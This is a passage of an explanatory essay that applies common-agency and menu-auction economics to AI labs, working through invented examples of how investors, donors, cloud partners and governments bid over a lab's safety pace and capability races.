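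In equilibrium, an industry's rate of protection is the product of two factors. The first is the same for every industry and depends on how much weight the politician gives to welfare and what share of the population belongs to an organised group. The second varies by industry. An organised industry gets more protection if its output is large compared with imports and demand for those imports responds little to price.

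Let b be the number of dollars in contributions that the politician would give up for one dollar of general welfare. When offers are truthful, a policy worth a dollar more to an organised group brings in a dollar more in contributions. A dollar gained by that group therefore counts as b + 1 to the politician, while a dollar gained by an unorganised person counts as b. *Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997), an empirical test of the theory, put b between 50 and 88 for the United States, so the advantage may be slight.

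A lab that cared about general welfare would weigh its plans the same way. The balanced plan is worth 3 more to the bidders than the paced plan, but the paced plan is worth 2 more to everyone taken together. The lab would switch to the paced plan if b were above 1.5, because 2b would then exceed 3. Nobody knows what b would be for a real lab.

Grossman and Helpman also found that free trade agreements are most likely to win political support when they might be socially harmful. An agreement can lead its members to buy from one another what outsiders would have sold them more cheaply. The exporters gain and the industries that compete with imports don't suffer, so hardly any organised group objects. Similarly, a lab and its backers might reach a deal easily because the people it would harm have no part in the negotiations.

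People exposed to AI risk are hard to organise, partly because each has so little at stake in any one decision. If each unit in the example is a billion dollars and the public is 300 million people, moving the lab from the balanced plan to the paced one is worth about $17 to each person. Finding out which plan the lab is following would probably take more than $17 worth of each person's time. Everyone also gains from the slower plan whether or not they helped pay for it.

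Free riding did no such damage in the menu auction when two donors shared the donor's role, but both donors took part, and each knew how much the plans were worth to the other. One person among 300 million has no reason to think their own offer would change the lab's choice, so most people would offer nothing.

An industry that wants a tariff can organize much more easily than the people a lab's plans might harm. Its firms are often few, they know who they are, and they can see the tariff's effect in their accounts. The risks from a lab's plans are uncertain and might fall on people in other countries, children, the backers of rival labs, or people not yet born. Many of these people have nothing else in common, and some cannot take part at all.

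The theory takes these differences as given. In *Protection For Sale*, an earlier version of their article, Grossman and Helpman (1992) mention the formation of lobby groups as a possible extension. Dixit and colleagues likewise assume a fixed set of lobbies, reasoning that only some people have connections to politicians and only some groups can overcome free riding.

Donors and governments can stand in for the public to some extent. A government can pay for its offers through taxes, which solves the free-rider problem, but companies lobby governments too. In Grossman and Helpman's later work on elections, parties give more weight to social welfare when more voters are well informed and when campaign spending sways the rest less. If the same holds for AI policy, a government would bid harder on the public's behalf when more voters understood what the labs were doing.

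### When one principal's money is worth more

In the basic auction, the agent, here the lab, values a dollar equally whoever pays it. Bernheim and Whinston relax this assumption for cases where a principal can do the agent a large favour while giving up little itself. The agent then maximises the sum of the weighted offers, αᵢfᵢ(s), where αᵢ is what the agent gains for each dollar that principal i gives up. This is equivalent to an ordinary menu auction in which each principal's payoffs are multiplied by its αᵢ. If the agent has no preferences of its own, truthful offers therefore lead it to the plan with the largest sum of weighted payoffs, αᵢgᵢ(s), so principals who give up less to provide the same benefit to the agent get more weight.

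In the three-plan example, let the donor's weight be 1 and the investor's α.

| | Fast | Balanced | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 10α | 8α + 5 | 3α + 7 |
| With α = 1 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| With α = 2 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| With α = 3 | 30 | 29 | 16 |

In this example, the lab switches to the fast plan if the investor's dollar is worth more than 2.5 donor dollars, and to the paced plan if the donor's dollar is worth more than 2.5 investor dollars. Otherwise it keeps to the balanced plan, so a modest difference in weight does not change its choice.

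With α at 3, the donor loses even though it offers everything the plans are worth to it, 5 for the balanced plan and 7 for the paced one. The investor gets the fast plan by giving up about 2.33, which is worth 7 to the lab. Bernheim and Whinston point out that the chosen action is still Pareto efficient, meaning that no other action would be better for one principal without being worse for another. This doesn't help the donor, because any plan that is one principal's clear favourite passes this test.

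Scarce computing power could give a cloud partner this kind of advantage. Suppose a cloud company has chips that it could rent to others for $1 million, and a lab that can't get any elsewhere for months would gain $3 million from using them. Each dollar the cloud company gives up is then worth three to the lab. A dollar from a donor is worth only one, because the lab can't use it to buy chips elsewhere. If this cloud company took the investor's place in the example, it would get the fast plan.

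Scarcity alone is not enough to create this advantage, though. If several labs were desperate for the same chips, the cloud company could rent them to another lab for nearly $3 million, so by supplying the first lab it would give up almost as much as that lab gained. The advantage is largest when the supplier has few other uses for the chips, perhaps because it built the data centre around one lab's needs, or when it rations capacity instead of raising the price. Rationing is common in Bernheim and Whinston's examples of influence, which include waiters with too many diners and academic secretaries who work for several professors.

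Other principals can also reward a lab at little expense to themselves. A government may spend very little to issue a permit that is worth a great deal to a lab. A respected safety donor might help a lab recruit researchers just by publicly approving of it, and the donor's weight would then be above 1 too.

### When a principal runs out of money

A donor may also care enough about a plan to pay for it but not have the money. In the example with equal weights, the investor loses 2 when the lab moves from the fast plan to the balanced one, and the donor has to make up that loss. If the donor's budget is below 2, the lab takes the fast plan. With unequal weights, the donor has to make up 2α. The move is worth 5 to the donor, so the balanced plan loses once α passes 2.5.

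| Donor's budget | Lab's plan | Investor nets | Donor nets | Lab earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Balanced | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Balanced | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Fast | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The donor pays only 2 for the balanced plan, so a budget of 3 is enough. But with that budget the donor can no longer offer 4 for the paced plan, so the investor can pay the lab less to keep it from choosing that plan. The investor gains 1 and the lab loses 1. A lab therefore has some interest in its donors being rich, even if it never collects most of what they could pay.

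When the donor's budget is 1, the total payoff falls from 13 to 10, yet the fast plan still counts as efficient under the theorem of Dixit and colleagues. Their definition of efficiency compares a plan only with plans and payments the parties can afford. The investor nets 9 from the fast plan and could get at most 8 from the balanced one, and the donor's budget is too small to change that.

If the donor's budget is exactly 2, it can make the balanced plan as attractive to the lab as the fast one, but it has no money left to break the tie. Ko (2011), in *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints*, shows that ties like this can mean no equilibrium exists. In Ko's example, two bidders each value their favourite action at 6 and the other's favourite at 1, and neither can pay more than 2. Suppose each offers 2 for its favourite. The definition of equilibrium in Dixit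 and colleagues lets a bidder assume that the agent will settle a tie in its favour, so whichever action the agent takes, the losing bidder expects to do better by getting the agent to choose again.

Ko changes the definition so that a bidder who has reached its limit cannot count on winning a tie. A truthful equilibrium then always exists, and every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, but some leave a possible gain unused. If the donor's budget is exactly 2, the lab could choose either the fast or the balanced plan. Either way, the investor nets 8 and the lab earns 2, but the donor gets 3 from the balanced plan and nothing from the fast one. Switching from the fast plan to the balanced one would help the donor and leave nobody worse off, but the donor can't pay the lab to switch.

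The original results hold again if every bidder is "deep-pocketed". Ko's condition is that a bidder would be worse off paying its whole budget for any action, even its favourite, than getting its least favourite action for free. The donor in the example would need a budget above 7 to meet this condition. Any budget above 2 is enough to secure the balanced plan here, but Ko's condition has to work for every menu auction.

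### When money has a different value to different people

Even a principal with enough money may find it harder to part with as it runs low. A foundation that has spent most of its endowment will probably feel the loss of another million dollars more than a large cloud company. The basic menu auction model leaves this out, so the agent's choice depends only on what the actions are worth and not on how the parties divide the gains. In the more general model of Dixit and colleagues, the choice and the division depend on each other. A donor that has just paid heavily for one safety programme might offer less for a slower release, although its opinion of the release has not changed.

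Dixit and colleagues use this model to study lobbies that compete for transfers from a government. Suppose the government can give money directly to any lobby, and each lobby makes truthful offers. A lobby will then pay a dollar for each extra dollar it receives. If one lobby stops contributing, the government can cut that lobby's transfer by the same amount, give the money to another lobby, and get it back as a larger contribution. The government loses nothing when any one lobby leaves, so no lobby has bargaining power and the government captures all the gains.

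Each lobby ends up no better off than if it had stayed out while the others lobbied, and worse off than if nobody had lobbied. But if nobody were lobbying, each would want to start. Dixit and colleagues call this a prisoners' dilemma. A lobby with no rivals would avoid it, keeping the whole gain if it could make the government a take-it-or-leave-it offer and some of the gain if the two sides negotiated.

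The closest parallel in a lab's finances is probably a funding round in which investors want more shares than the lab is selling. Suppose two investors each value a block of shares at 10 more than its nominal price. If one refuses to pay extra, the lab can sell to the other, so it gets the full 10 whichever one buys. Investors who are this easy to replace would get little say over the lab's pace in return for their money.

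The result depends on the government being able to move money without waste. If it can favour a lobby only through tariffs or subsidies that distort the economy, a lost contributor is harder to replace, and each lobby keeps part of the gain. Dixit and colleagues suggest that lobbies might therefore support a rule that limits a government to inefficient ways of helping them. Similarly, a lab can easily replace one investor's cash with another's, but it may have to redesign its systems to replace a cloud partner. In that case, the cloud partner keeps more bargaining power, and more of the gains, than the investor.

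### Safety that customers do not fully pay for

Customers do pay the lab, but it may still invest too little in safety, as the provider can in Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain. Events in the model happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each firm separately.
3. The firms decide how much safety training to add themselves.
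4. The firms compete for customers.

The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of any accidents. The provider benefits from a safer model only through the higher fees it can negotiate, and it negotiates them after it has spent the money on safety.

For the case where the firms also invest in safety and pay a flat subscription, Tsoy's formulas give a simple measure of the shortfall. The provider's investment, as a share of the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is

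φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its safety data carries over to the firms' own tasks. Both range from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. It invests even less if the firms pay for each unit of text they process, because the fee also discourages them from using the model.

Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. Together, the firms would be willing to pay the provider for more safety, but each negotiates alone. Unlike bidders in a menu auction, they make no offers before the provider chooses its level of safety. Subsidizing the provider's safety work, partly through taxes on the companies involved, might help.

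Competition tends to make the firms overinvest in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals and can take business from them. The same motive makes them willing to pay more for a safer model. When the provider does all the safety work, this can offset some or all of its tendency to underinvest.

Tsoy's model covers minor failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the level of safety best for everyone is presumably higher than the level that maximises the industry's profit.

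## What happens when funders cannot see the lab's safety work?

In the three-plan example, the donor can pay for the balanced plan because it can see which plan the lab follows. A lot of safety work is harder to see. A funder can read the test results a lab publishes but can't easily tell how hard the staff looked for problems. Economists call a choice that principals cannot observe a hidden action. Principals cannot pay for this choice directly, so they pay for results that depend partly on the action and partly on luck, such as a year without a serious incident.

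Paying for results is expensive when the agent is risk-averse, meaning it would accept a lower average income in return for a steadier one. Such an agent wants extra pay for the risk that it works well but bad luck spoils the result. A single principal faces this cost too. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* analyzes what happens when several principals face it separately.

### The cheapest way to get the wrong action

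In this invented example, a lab can do its safety work carefully or carelessly. Careful work gives it a 90% chance of avoiding a serious incident that year, and careless work a 50% chance. A total payment of y adds √y to the lab's payoff, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Careful work lowers that payoff by 2, and the lab could get a payoff of 3 by turning all its funders away.

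If the funders could watch the lab, they would pay 25 for careful work, because √25 − 2 = 3. Since they see only whether an incident happens, the cheapest way to get careful work is to pay 30.25 after a year without an incident and 0.25 after a year with one. That costs 27.25 on average, compared with a flat 9 for careless work. A single funder would therefore pay for careful work if it valued that work at least 18.25 more than careless work.

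Suppose five funders share the benefits and the payments equally. Each pays 6.05 after a good year and 0.05 after a bad one, or 5.45 on average. Any one of them could change its offer so that the lab gets 9 whatever happens, by collecting 15.2 from the lab after a good year and paying it 8.8 after a bad one. This insures the lab against the other four funders' incentives, so the lab has no reason to be careful. The funder now collects 3.2 on average instead of paying 5.45, a gain of 8.65, and loses only its fifth of the benefit of careful work. The funders can therefore sustain careful work only if it is worth at least 5 × 8.65 = 43.25 to the group.

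| Number of funders | Careful work can be an equilibrium if its extra worth is at least | Careless work can be an equilibrium if that worth is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.25 | 18.25 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 43.25 | 91.25 |

If careful work is worth an extra 30 to the five funders together, they would buy it as a group but get careless work when they act separately. If it is worth an extra 60, acting separately can lead to either careful or careless work. Careless work is still possible because, when the others each pay a flat amount, a funder that wants careful work has to cover the whole extra cost of 18.25 for a benefit to itself of only 12.

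The funders at least get the lab's chosen action at the lowest possible cost, though it may be the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston explain that any funder can cancel out the others' offers and replace the combined total with one it prefers. If that total contained any waste, one of the funders would remove it and keep the savings.

Acting separately need not do any harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

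- The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average income.
- The agent has no preference among the actions.
- The agent's favourite action is also the best one for the principals as a group, so flat pay is enough.

In each case, the principals would lose nothing from hidden action if they cooperated. Bernheim and Whinston show that the cooperative result is then an equilibrium, and that no group of principals could do better by changing their offers together. The last condition also covers principals who are only dividing a fixed total, since their best joint choice is whatever action is easiest for the agent.

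If an agent is risk-averse and its choice responds smoothly to pay, the cooperative result cannot be an equilibrium unless flat pay would achieve it. The lab in the example can still be careful in equilibrium because it has only two levels of care, so a small change in its pay may not change its choice.

When the agent can vary its effort by degrees, Bernheim and Whinston find that the principals free ride and effort is too low. Each of J principals weighs 1/J of the joint gain from more effort against the full extra cost of inducing it. The result requires that pay rise more steeply with results to induce higher effort, which exposes the agent to more risk. The theory can be tested on health insurers that pay the same doctors, since they face a similar temptation to free ride.

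The insurance in the example works only if a funder can charge the lab after a good year, which a donor usually can't do. But Lefebvre and Martimort found that banning negative payments doesn't restore efficiency when effort is unobserved.

### How the reward rate falls with the number of funders

A simple model with linear pay shows how large the loss can be. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2008) sets out a version with two principals. It builds on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) extended to larger numbers of principals.

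The lab chooses an amount of effort e, which costs it ke²/2, so a higher k means the cost of each extra unit of effort rises faster. Everyone sees a score equal to e plus random noise with variance v. A unit of effort is worth bᵢ to principal i and b to all n principals together. Principal i pays αᵢ for each point of the score, plus or minus a fixed fee, and the rates sum to α.

The lab responds with effort e = α/k. If r is its aversion to risk, it also needs rvα²/2 in compensation for its uncertain pay. Because principal i can use the fixed fee to collect whatever the lab gains, it chooses αᵢ to maximise its joint payoff with the lab:

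(bᵢ + α₋ᵢ)e − ke²/2 − rvα²/2,

where α₋ᵢ is the total rate that the other principals pay. Substituting e = α/k and setting the effect of a small change in αᵢ to zero gives

bᵢ − αᵢ = rkv·α.

The right-hand side is the same for every principal. Each one therefore pays less than effort is worth to it, and the shortfall is equally large for all of them. Adding up the n equations gives b − α = n·rkv·α, so the total reward rate is

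α = b/(1 + n·rkv).

Suppose safety work has b = 12 and rkv = 1. One funder that received all the benefits would pay a rate of 6, but five funders would pay a combined rate of only 2. If the score had no noise, v would be zero and the rate would be 12 for any number of funders.

We now add a capability task that is worth as much per unit of effort but has a much more reliable score, with rkv = 0.1.

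| Number of funders | Safety rate | Capability rate | Capability rate ÷ safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Adding funders weakens the rewards for both safety and capability work, but it weakens the reward for safety much more. Going from one funder to five cuts the total payoff from safety work by 44% and the payoff from capability work by only 7%. This gap comes entirely from safety scores being noisier than capability scores, since none of the funders here prefers capability. It would disappear if safety scores became as reliable as capability scores, perhaps through better audits.

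Nobody has measured r, k or v for a real lab, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The calculation assumes that the lab's dislike of risk doesn't depend on its wealth, that the two tasks don't affect each other's cost or noise, and that principals offer linear contracts. Maier and Ottaviani explain that a linear contract is a best reply when the other principals' contracts are linear, but equilibria with nonlinear contracts may also exist.

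### Which funders count

The formula depends on the total value of safety, not on who receives it. Suppose one of the five funders values a unit of safety effort at 8 and the other four value it at 1 each. The total rate is still 2, but the first funder pays the lab 6 per point of its safety score and each of the others charges it 1 per point. The four do this because, like the funder in the earlier example, each insures the lab against the large reward for a fixed fee and loses little when the lab makes less effort.

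Few funders would openly write a contract that penalises good safety results, but cutting support for a lab whose safety record has attracted money from elsewhere might have a similar effect. If nobody can penalise good results in any way, the four small funders pay nothing, the large one pays 4, and the total rate doubles from 2 to 4.

Only funders who can base payments on a score count towards n. An investor who never sees the results of a safety test can't cancel out part of the donor's reward for doing well on it. Maier and Ottaviani describe an extreme case from Holmström and Milgrom, in which each of two principals cares about a different task and can pay only for that task. If the tasks and the noise in their scores are independent, the principals lose nothing by acting separately.

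Separate information helps less when all the funders care about the same task. Suppose each of five equal funders has its own safety score, with independent noise and rkv = 1, and pays the lab based only on that score. Each pays a rate of 1.2, for a total of 6. If they cooperated, they could average the five scores to remove most of the noise and pay a total rate of 10.

Maier and Ottaviani find that sharing information among funders usually helps but can backfire. In the next example, two funders value safety effort at 12 in total, and r and k are both 1. The noise variance is 2 for one funder's score and 0.5 for the other's.

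| Worth to the less-informed funder | Worth to the better-informed funder | Total payoff with separate scores | Total payoff with shared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

Sharing scores gives the funders more information, but it also lets each one reduce its own reward when the other already pays a lot. In the middle row, the harm from reduced rewards slightly outweighs the benefit of more information. In the last row, the less-informed funder would pay nothing anyway, so passing on its score can only help.

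Maier and Ottaviani describe the range in which sharing information does harm as relatively small. They also find that principals who decide separately whether to share will settle on whichever arrangement is better, if each always receives a fixed fraction of the total payoff. For a lab's funders, the main risk is probably that a donor with good access to the lab will share what it learns with an investor that cares somewhat less about safety and has been basing its payments on its own rough measure of the lab's safety work.

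### When safety and capability compete for staff

So far, paying more for capability has had no effect on the lab's safety work. In practice the two often need the same engineers and the same computing power. Let γ measure how much work on one task raises the cost of work on the other. If γ is 0 the tasks are independent, and if γ is 1 only the total amount of work matters. For values of γ below 1, the lab's safety effort is proportional to

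safety rate − γ × capability rate,

as long as this is positive. At the rates that one funder paid above, the lab gives up safety work once γ passes 0.55. At the rates five funders paid, it does so once γ passes 0.25. Funders who foresaw this would change their rates, so these thresholds describe only how the lab responds to the rates it already has.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, concentrate on the case in which only total effort matters, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, as critics of paying teachers by test scores have argued. By the same logic, a funder that wants good safety work from a lab may do better by not rewarding capability scores than by rewarding a poor measure of safety. This works only if the lab would do some safety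 work without a reward, because it or its staff care about safety.

A single funder could choose to limit its rewards for capability, since they draw staff away from safety work. When a lab has several funders, each has less reason to hold back because the others bear part of the loss. Unrestricted money from a donor may therefore have little effect on the lab's priorities if an investor ties the next round of funding to capability results.

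Holmström and Milgrom also point out that an employer with several tasks to assign can control incentives through how it groups them into jobs. A lab could give safety work to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on capability, although the safety and capability teams would still need computing power and the attention of the same executives. *Incentives in Common Agency* considers several tasks and several principals together and proposes a contingent monitoring scheme. If the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as it becomes richer, the principals' separate rewards can then make the agent treat the tasks as complements.

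### When the lab cannot pay for its failures

If the lab were risk-neutral, it could in principle pay each funder a fixed sum and keep everything its work earned. It would then bear all the consequences of its choices and have no reason to be careless. But a lab can't lose more than it owns, and some of the accidents that worry safety donors would cause far larger losses.

In *Robust Contracts in Common Agency*, Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022) study a risk-neutral manager who runs projects for two investors and whose total pay cannot fall below zero. The investors can't see what the manager does, and they know only some of the manager's possible actions. Each investor therefore chooses the contract with the best guaranteed payoff, whatever else the manager can do. This seems a reasonable description of a lab's backers, who may not know all the ways a lab could improve its results.

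The best contracts link each investor's income to the manager's, so that any action that raises one also raises the other. Everyone gets a share of the combined output of all the projects. When the investors compete, they leave the manager a smaller share than if they cooperated, which lowers the total payoff. This happens because an investor that takes more for itself weakens the manager's motivation, and the other investor bears part of the loss.

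If the manager could owe money, the outcome would be efficient. The comparison between competition and cooperation can also reverse if the floor of zero on the manager's pay applies to each investor's contract separately, as it might if each project were in a different country. Each investor then has to pay a fee for its share of the output, and the manager keeps more than if the investors had cooperated. A lab that financed each data centre through a separate company might be closer to this case, though Marku and colleagues don't discuss AI.

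Their total also leaves out losses to the public, so even a contract that gave the manager all the output would not make a lab take full account of a catastrophe.

### When the lab knows more than its funders

A lab may also have hidden information, meaning facts that it knows but its principals do not. For example, funders can see how long a lab delays a release to run more tests, but they may not know how much each week of delay costs the lab.

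A lab with low costs can pretend to have high ones and ask for more compensation. To prevent this, funders must leave a low-cost lab some profit, which economists call an information rent. The more weeks of delay funders buy from high-cost labs, the more a low-cost lab could gain by imitating one, and the larger the rent has to be. To limit this rent, even a single funder buys less delay from a high-cost lab than it would if it knew the lab's costs.

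*A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) shows how this gets worse with several principals. Its example is a polluting utility that must accept all its regulators' terms or shut down. An environmental agency wants less output, and a utility commission wants more. Each regulator tries to reduce the firm's rent and ignores the harm this does to the other regulators' aims.

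In the smooth equilibrium that most applied work uses, the principals buy a quantity at which the value of the last unit to all of them together equals

θ + n·F(θ)/f(θ).

Here θ is the agent's true cost per unit, F(θ) is the probability that the cost is θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of costs at θ. If the principals cooperated, 1 would replace n. If they knew the agent's cost, the value of the last unit would equal θ.

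Suppose a week of delay costs the lab θ million dollars, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Then F(θ)/f(θ) = θ − 1. Suppose also that after q weeks of delay, a little more delay is worth 12 − q million dollars per week to the funders combined.

| Cost of a week to the lab | Weeks bought if funders know the cost | Weeks bought by funders acting together | Weeks bought by five funders acting separately |
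|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| $1.5 million | 10.5 | 10 | 8 |
| $2 million | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The five funders take more from the lab, cutting the profit of a lab with the lowest cost from $10 million to $8 million. But they get so much less delay that their combined gain also falls, from about $50.2 million to $47.5 million on average.

Other equilibria exist, and the principals may prefer one with a minimum quantity. For instance, if they all refuse to pay for a delay of less than seven weeks, no single principal can cut the delay to five. Martimort and colleagues show that such a floor limits the waste by stopping principals from reducing the highest-cost agents' quantity too far. The floor works as a limited form of cooperation, although each principal still makes its own offer.

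### When the lab can refuse some offers

A lab can turn down a donor and still accept an investor's money, which limits how much the donor can demand. Even so, the funders take too much of the lab's rent, in what Martimort and Stole call a "tragedy of the commons". Each funder may also influence only some types of lab.

The distribution of benefits now matters, although it didn't in the linear model of hidden action. *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2015), an earlier version of their paper, assumes that every unit is worth the same amount sᵢ to principal i. A principal that wants more of the agent's action then behaves as if a unit were worth sᵢ − F(θ)/f(θ) to it, or zero if that is negative.

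For the highest-cost lab in the example, F(θ)/f(θ) is 1. Two funders that each value a week of delay at $1.5 million would together behave as if it were worth $1 million. If one valued it at $2.5 million and the other at $0.5 million, they would behave as if it were worth $1.5 million. A single funder that valued it at the full $3 million would behave as if it were worth $2 million. In this model, one large safety donor would buy more delay than many small ones with the same total valuation.

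Hidden information can also make compromise less likely. Martimort and Stole describe an equilibrium in which two lobbyists want opposite policies from a politician whose views they cannot see. Neither lobbyist pays for a middle range of policies, and many politicians choose policies at the edges of that range. A lab could likewise drop a balanced plan if the investor and the donor each paid only for plans near their own favourite.

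Their model of a legislator dividing a budget between two interest groups gives a similar result even without a gap. With hidden information, the legislator gives a larger share of the budget to the group they already favour. The groups also compete less for the legislator, whose payoff falls. So although a lab earns more when its truthful bidders disagree more, its private views may weaken the bidding between them.

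### Why funders offer menus

The shortcut of having the agent report its private information fails when there are several principals, so theorists instead let each principal offer a menu from which the agent chooses. *Decomposing Common Agency* explains that menus can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of more complicated arrangements.

An option on a menu can matter even if nobody takes it. Suppose a cloud company offers a lab extra chips at a high price, and the lab never buys them. The lab could still buy them if an investor made its own terms worse, so the investor may have less to gain from doing so. *Decomposing Common Agency* calls such options "strategic shields". This option would not appear if the cloud company listed only one option for each possible report by the lab.

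The paper's method finds equilibria without searching through every possible menu. For each principal, it calculates how much the agent could get from that principal's contract by also choosing the best contracts from the other menus. This reduces each principal's problem to an ordinary one with a single principal and agent. The last step is to check for ties. If the agent likes two combinations of contracts equally, one principal's offer may make sense only if the agent picks the first combination, while another's makes sense only if the agent picks the second. The separate solutions then do not form an equilibrium.

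This method works best when each principal cares only about its own contract with the agent. That may be true of two customers who buy different services from a lab. It is less likely for an investor and a donor who both care about the lab's overall pace, and for them the method needs strong extra assumptions about how the lab chooses.

Even when principals have separate contracts, the outcome depends on whether the lab's activities for them are substitutes or complements. Suppose a government pays for secure models and a donor pays for safety research. If both need the same engineers, the activities are substitutes. When the government buys less to reduce the lab's rent, the engineers have more time for the donor's research. The government ignores the donor's gain, so it cuts its purchases less than the two would if they decided together.

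The two activities are complements if the research makes the secure models easier to build and the models make the research easier to do. In that case, a cut by the government also reduces the lab's work for the donor. The government ignores this loss as well, so it cuts too much. Separate funders therefore waste more when their projects support each other, which is also when cooperation would help them most.

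### A lab that knows its own test results

Hidden test results are more complicated to analyze than hidden costs. Martimort and colleagues assume that the agent's information affects its costs but not the value of its action to the principals. But if a lab's private tests reveal a dangerous fault, a week of delay becomes more valuable to a safety donor. The direction of the problem then depends on how the results affect the lab's costs.

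Suppose a lab that finds a serious fault wants some delay anyway, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. Delay then costs it less than it costs a lab with clean results. In the example, funders pay the lab with the lowest cost to delay for the full 11 weeks, however many funders there are. When they try to reduce the lab's rent, they mainly shorten the delays of labs with clean results, where less is at stake.

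The opposite could happen if the tests raise concern because the model is unusually capable. Such a model might also earn the most money on release, so every week of delay would be expensive. The lab with the most worrying results would then be the high-cost lab, and five separate funders would buy only 5 weeks from it. Funders may have no way to tell which position a lab is in.

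## When does bidding for several labs become a capability race?

The examples so far involved one lab, whose plan affected only its own principals and the public. When two labs compete, one lab's pace also changes the value of the other lab's plans. The labs can then end up in a race even if each strikes an efficient bargain with its own principals.

In this invented example, two labs each choose between a fast plan and a balanced plan. Each number is the total payoff to one lab's "side", meaning the lab and its principals.

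| | Lab B balanced | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A balanced | A's side 13, B's side 13 | A's side 8, B's side 15 |
| Lab A fast | A's side 15, B's side 8 | A's side 9, B's side 9 |

If Lab B chooses the balanced plan, Lab A's side gets 15 from going fast and 13 from staying balanced. If Lab B goes fast, A's side gets 9 from going fast and 8 from staying balanced. Going fast is better for A's side whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for B's side. The result is a capability race in which both labs go fast and the two sides get 18 in total, instead of the 26 they would get if both labs stayed balanced.

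Better bargaining inside each lab would not help. Suppose Lab A has an investor and a donor, who value the outcomes like this:

| | Worth to A's investor | Worth to A's donor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs balanced | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Only Lab A fast | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Only Lab B fast | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Both labs fast | 8 | 1 | 9 |

If Lab B is balanced and Lab A goes fast, the investor gains 6 and the donor loses 4, so the investor outbids the donor. If Lab B is fast, the investor gains 3 from the same move and the donor loses 2, so the investor wins again. In both cases, the principals bid truthfully and the lab chooses the plan that is efficient for its own side. The investor ends up with an outcome worth 8, the same as if both labs had stayed balanced, but has to pay the lab 2 to outbid the donor.

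### Principals who can pay both labs

The bargain at Lab A ignores the harm to B's side because B's principals have no part in it. Prat and Rustichini (2001), in *Games Played through Agents*, study the case where every principal can make offers to every agent. The rules are the same as in the menu auction, except that several agents choose simultaneously and a principal's payment to each agent depends only on that agent's own action. Each agent cares about its own action and income, but not about what the other agents do.

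One of their examples is a prisoners' dilemma with the same structure as the two labs. To apply it, we can treat each lab's backers as a single principal and assume that the labs care only about money. The following offers form an equilibrium:

| | Offer to Lab A | Offer to Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| A's backers | 2 for fast | 2 for balanced |
| B's backers | 2 for balanced | 2 for fast |

Each lab can earn 2 from either plan, and in equilibrium both choose the balanced one. Each group of backers pays 2 to the rival lab and nets 11, compared with 9 from a race. A's backers could get their own lab to go fast by adding a cent to their offer, but they would then be paying both labs and net just under 11. If they stopped paying Lab B, Lab B would go fast and leave them with 8.

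The labs may take more of the gains than this. Under Prat and Rustichini's conditions, each group could pay the rival lab anything from 2 to 5 in equilibrium. At 5, each group nets only 8, less than it would get from the race, but it gains nothing if it alone stops paying.

Efficiency is harder to reach when one principal needs both labs to slow down and another needs only one to speed up. Suppose a donor gets 10 if both labs stay balanced and nothing otherwise, while a chip supplier gets 6 if at least one lab goes fast. It would be efficient for both labs to stay balanced, but the supplier can offer up to 6 to whichever lab is cheaper to win over. The donor therefore has to promise 6 to each lab, and the total of 12 is more than the 10 it would gain.

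Prat and Rustichini call this the opposite interests game and show that it has an efficient equilibrium only if the first principal's stake is at least twice the second's. Otherwise the principals can only randomise their offers, and at least one lab sometimes goes fast. By the same arithmetic, a donor who needed six labs to hold back would have to value the result at six times the supplier's stake.

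Their general test for agents with two actions, who care only about money, is whether the game is "balanced". The test compares the principals' possible deviations, in proportions that make every principal switch each agent equally often. In the example, it compares one deviation by the donor, giving up on both labs, with two by the supplier, buying Lab A and buying Lab B. The donor would lose 10 and the supplier would gain 12, so no fixed set of offers can deter all three deviations.

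The result is worse still if adoption depends on a majority of the labs. Suppose a safety standard takes effect when three of five labs adopt it. A donor would have to pay exactly three labs, because a fourth payment would be wasted, and if the donor paid fewer, the opponent could block the standard for almost nothing. But the donor could then replace one of the three with an unpaid lab for a tiny sum, so these offers are not stable either. No equilibrium makes adoption certain, however much more the donor cares about it than the opponent does.

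An efficient equilibrium always exists when there is only one agent, as in the earlier menu auctions. The same is true when there is only one principal, as long as the agents don't care about one another's actions. With several of both, an efficient equilibrium may not exist, and Prat and Rustichini show that making payments to one agent depend on the other agents' actions does not solve this problem.

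### Bids that keep a rival from gaining

A lab may also pay for something mainly to keep it from a rival. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses the sale of an object whose buyer may harm the losing bidders, where the amount of harm depends on who buys and who loses. It derives the auction that earns the seller the most.

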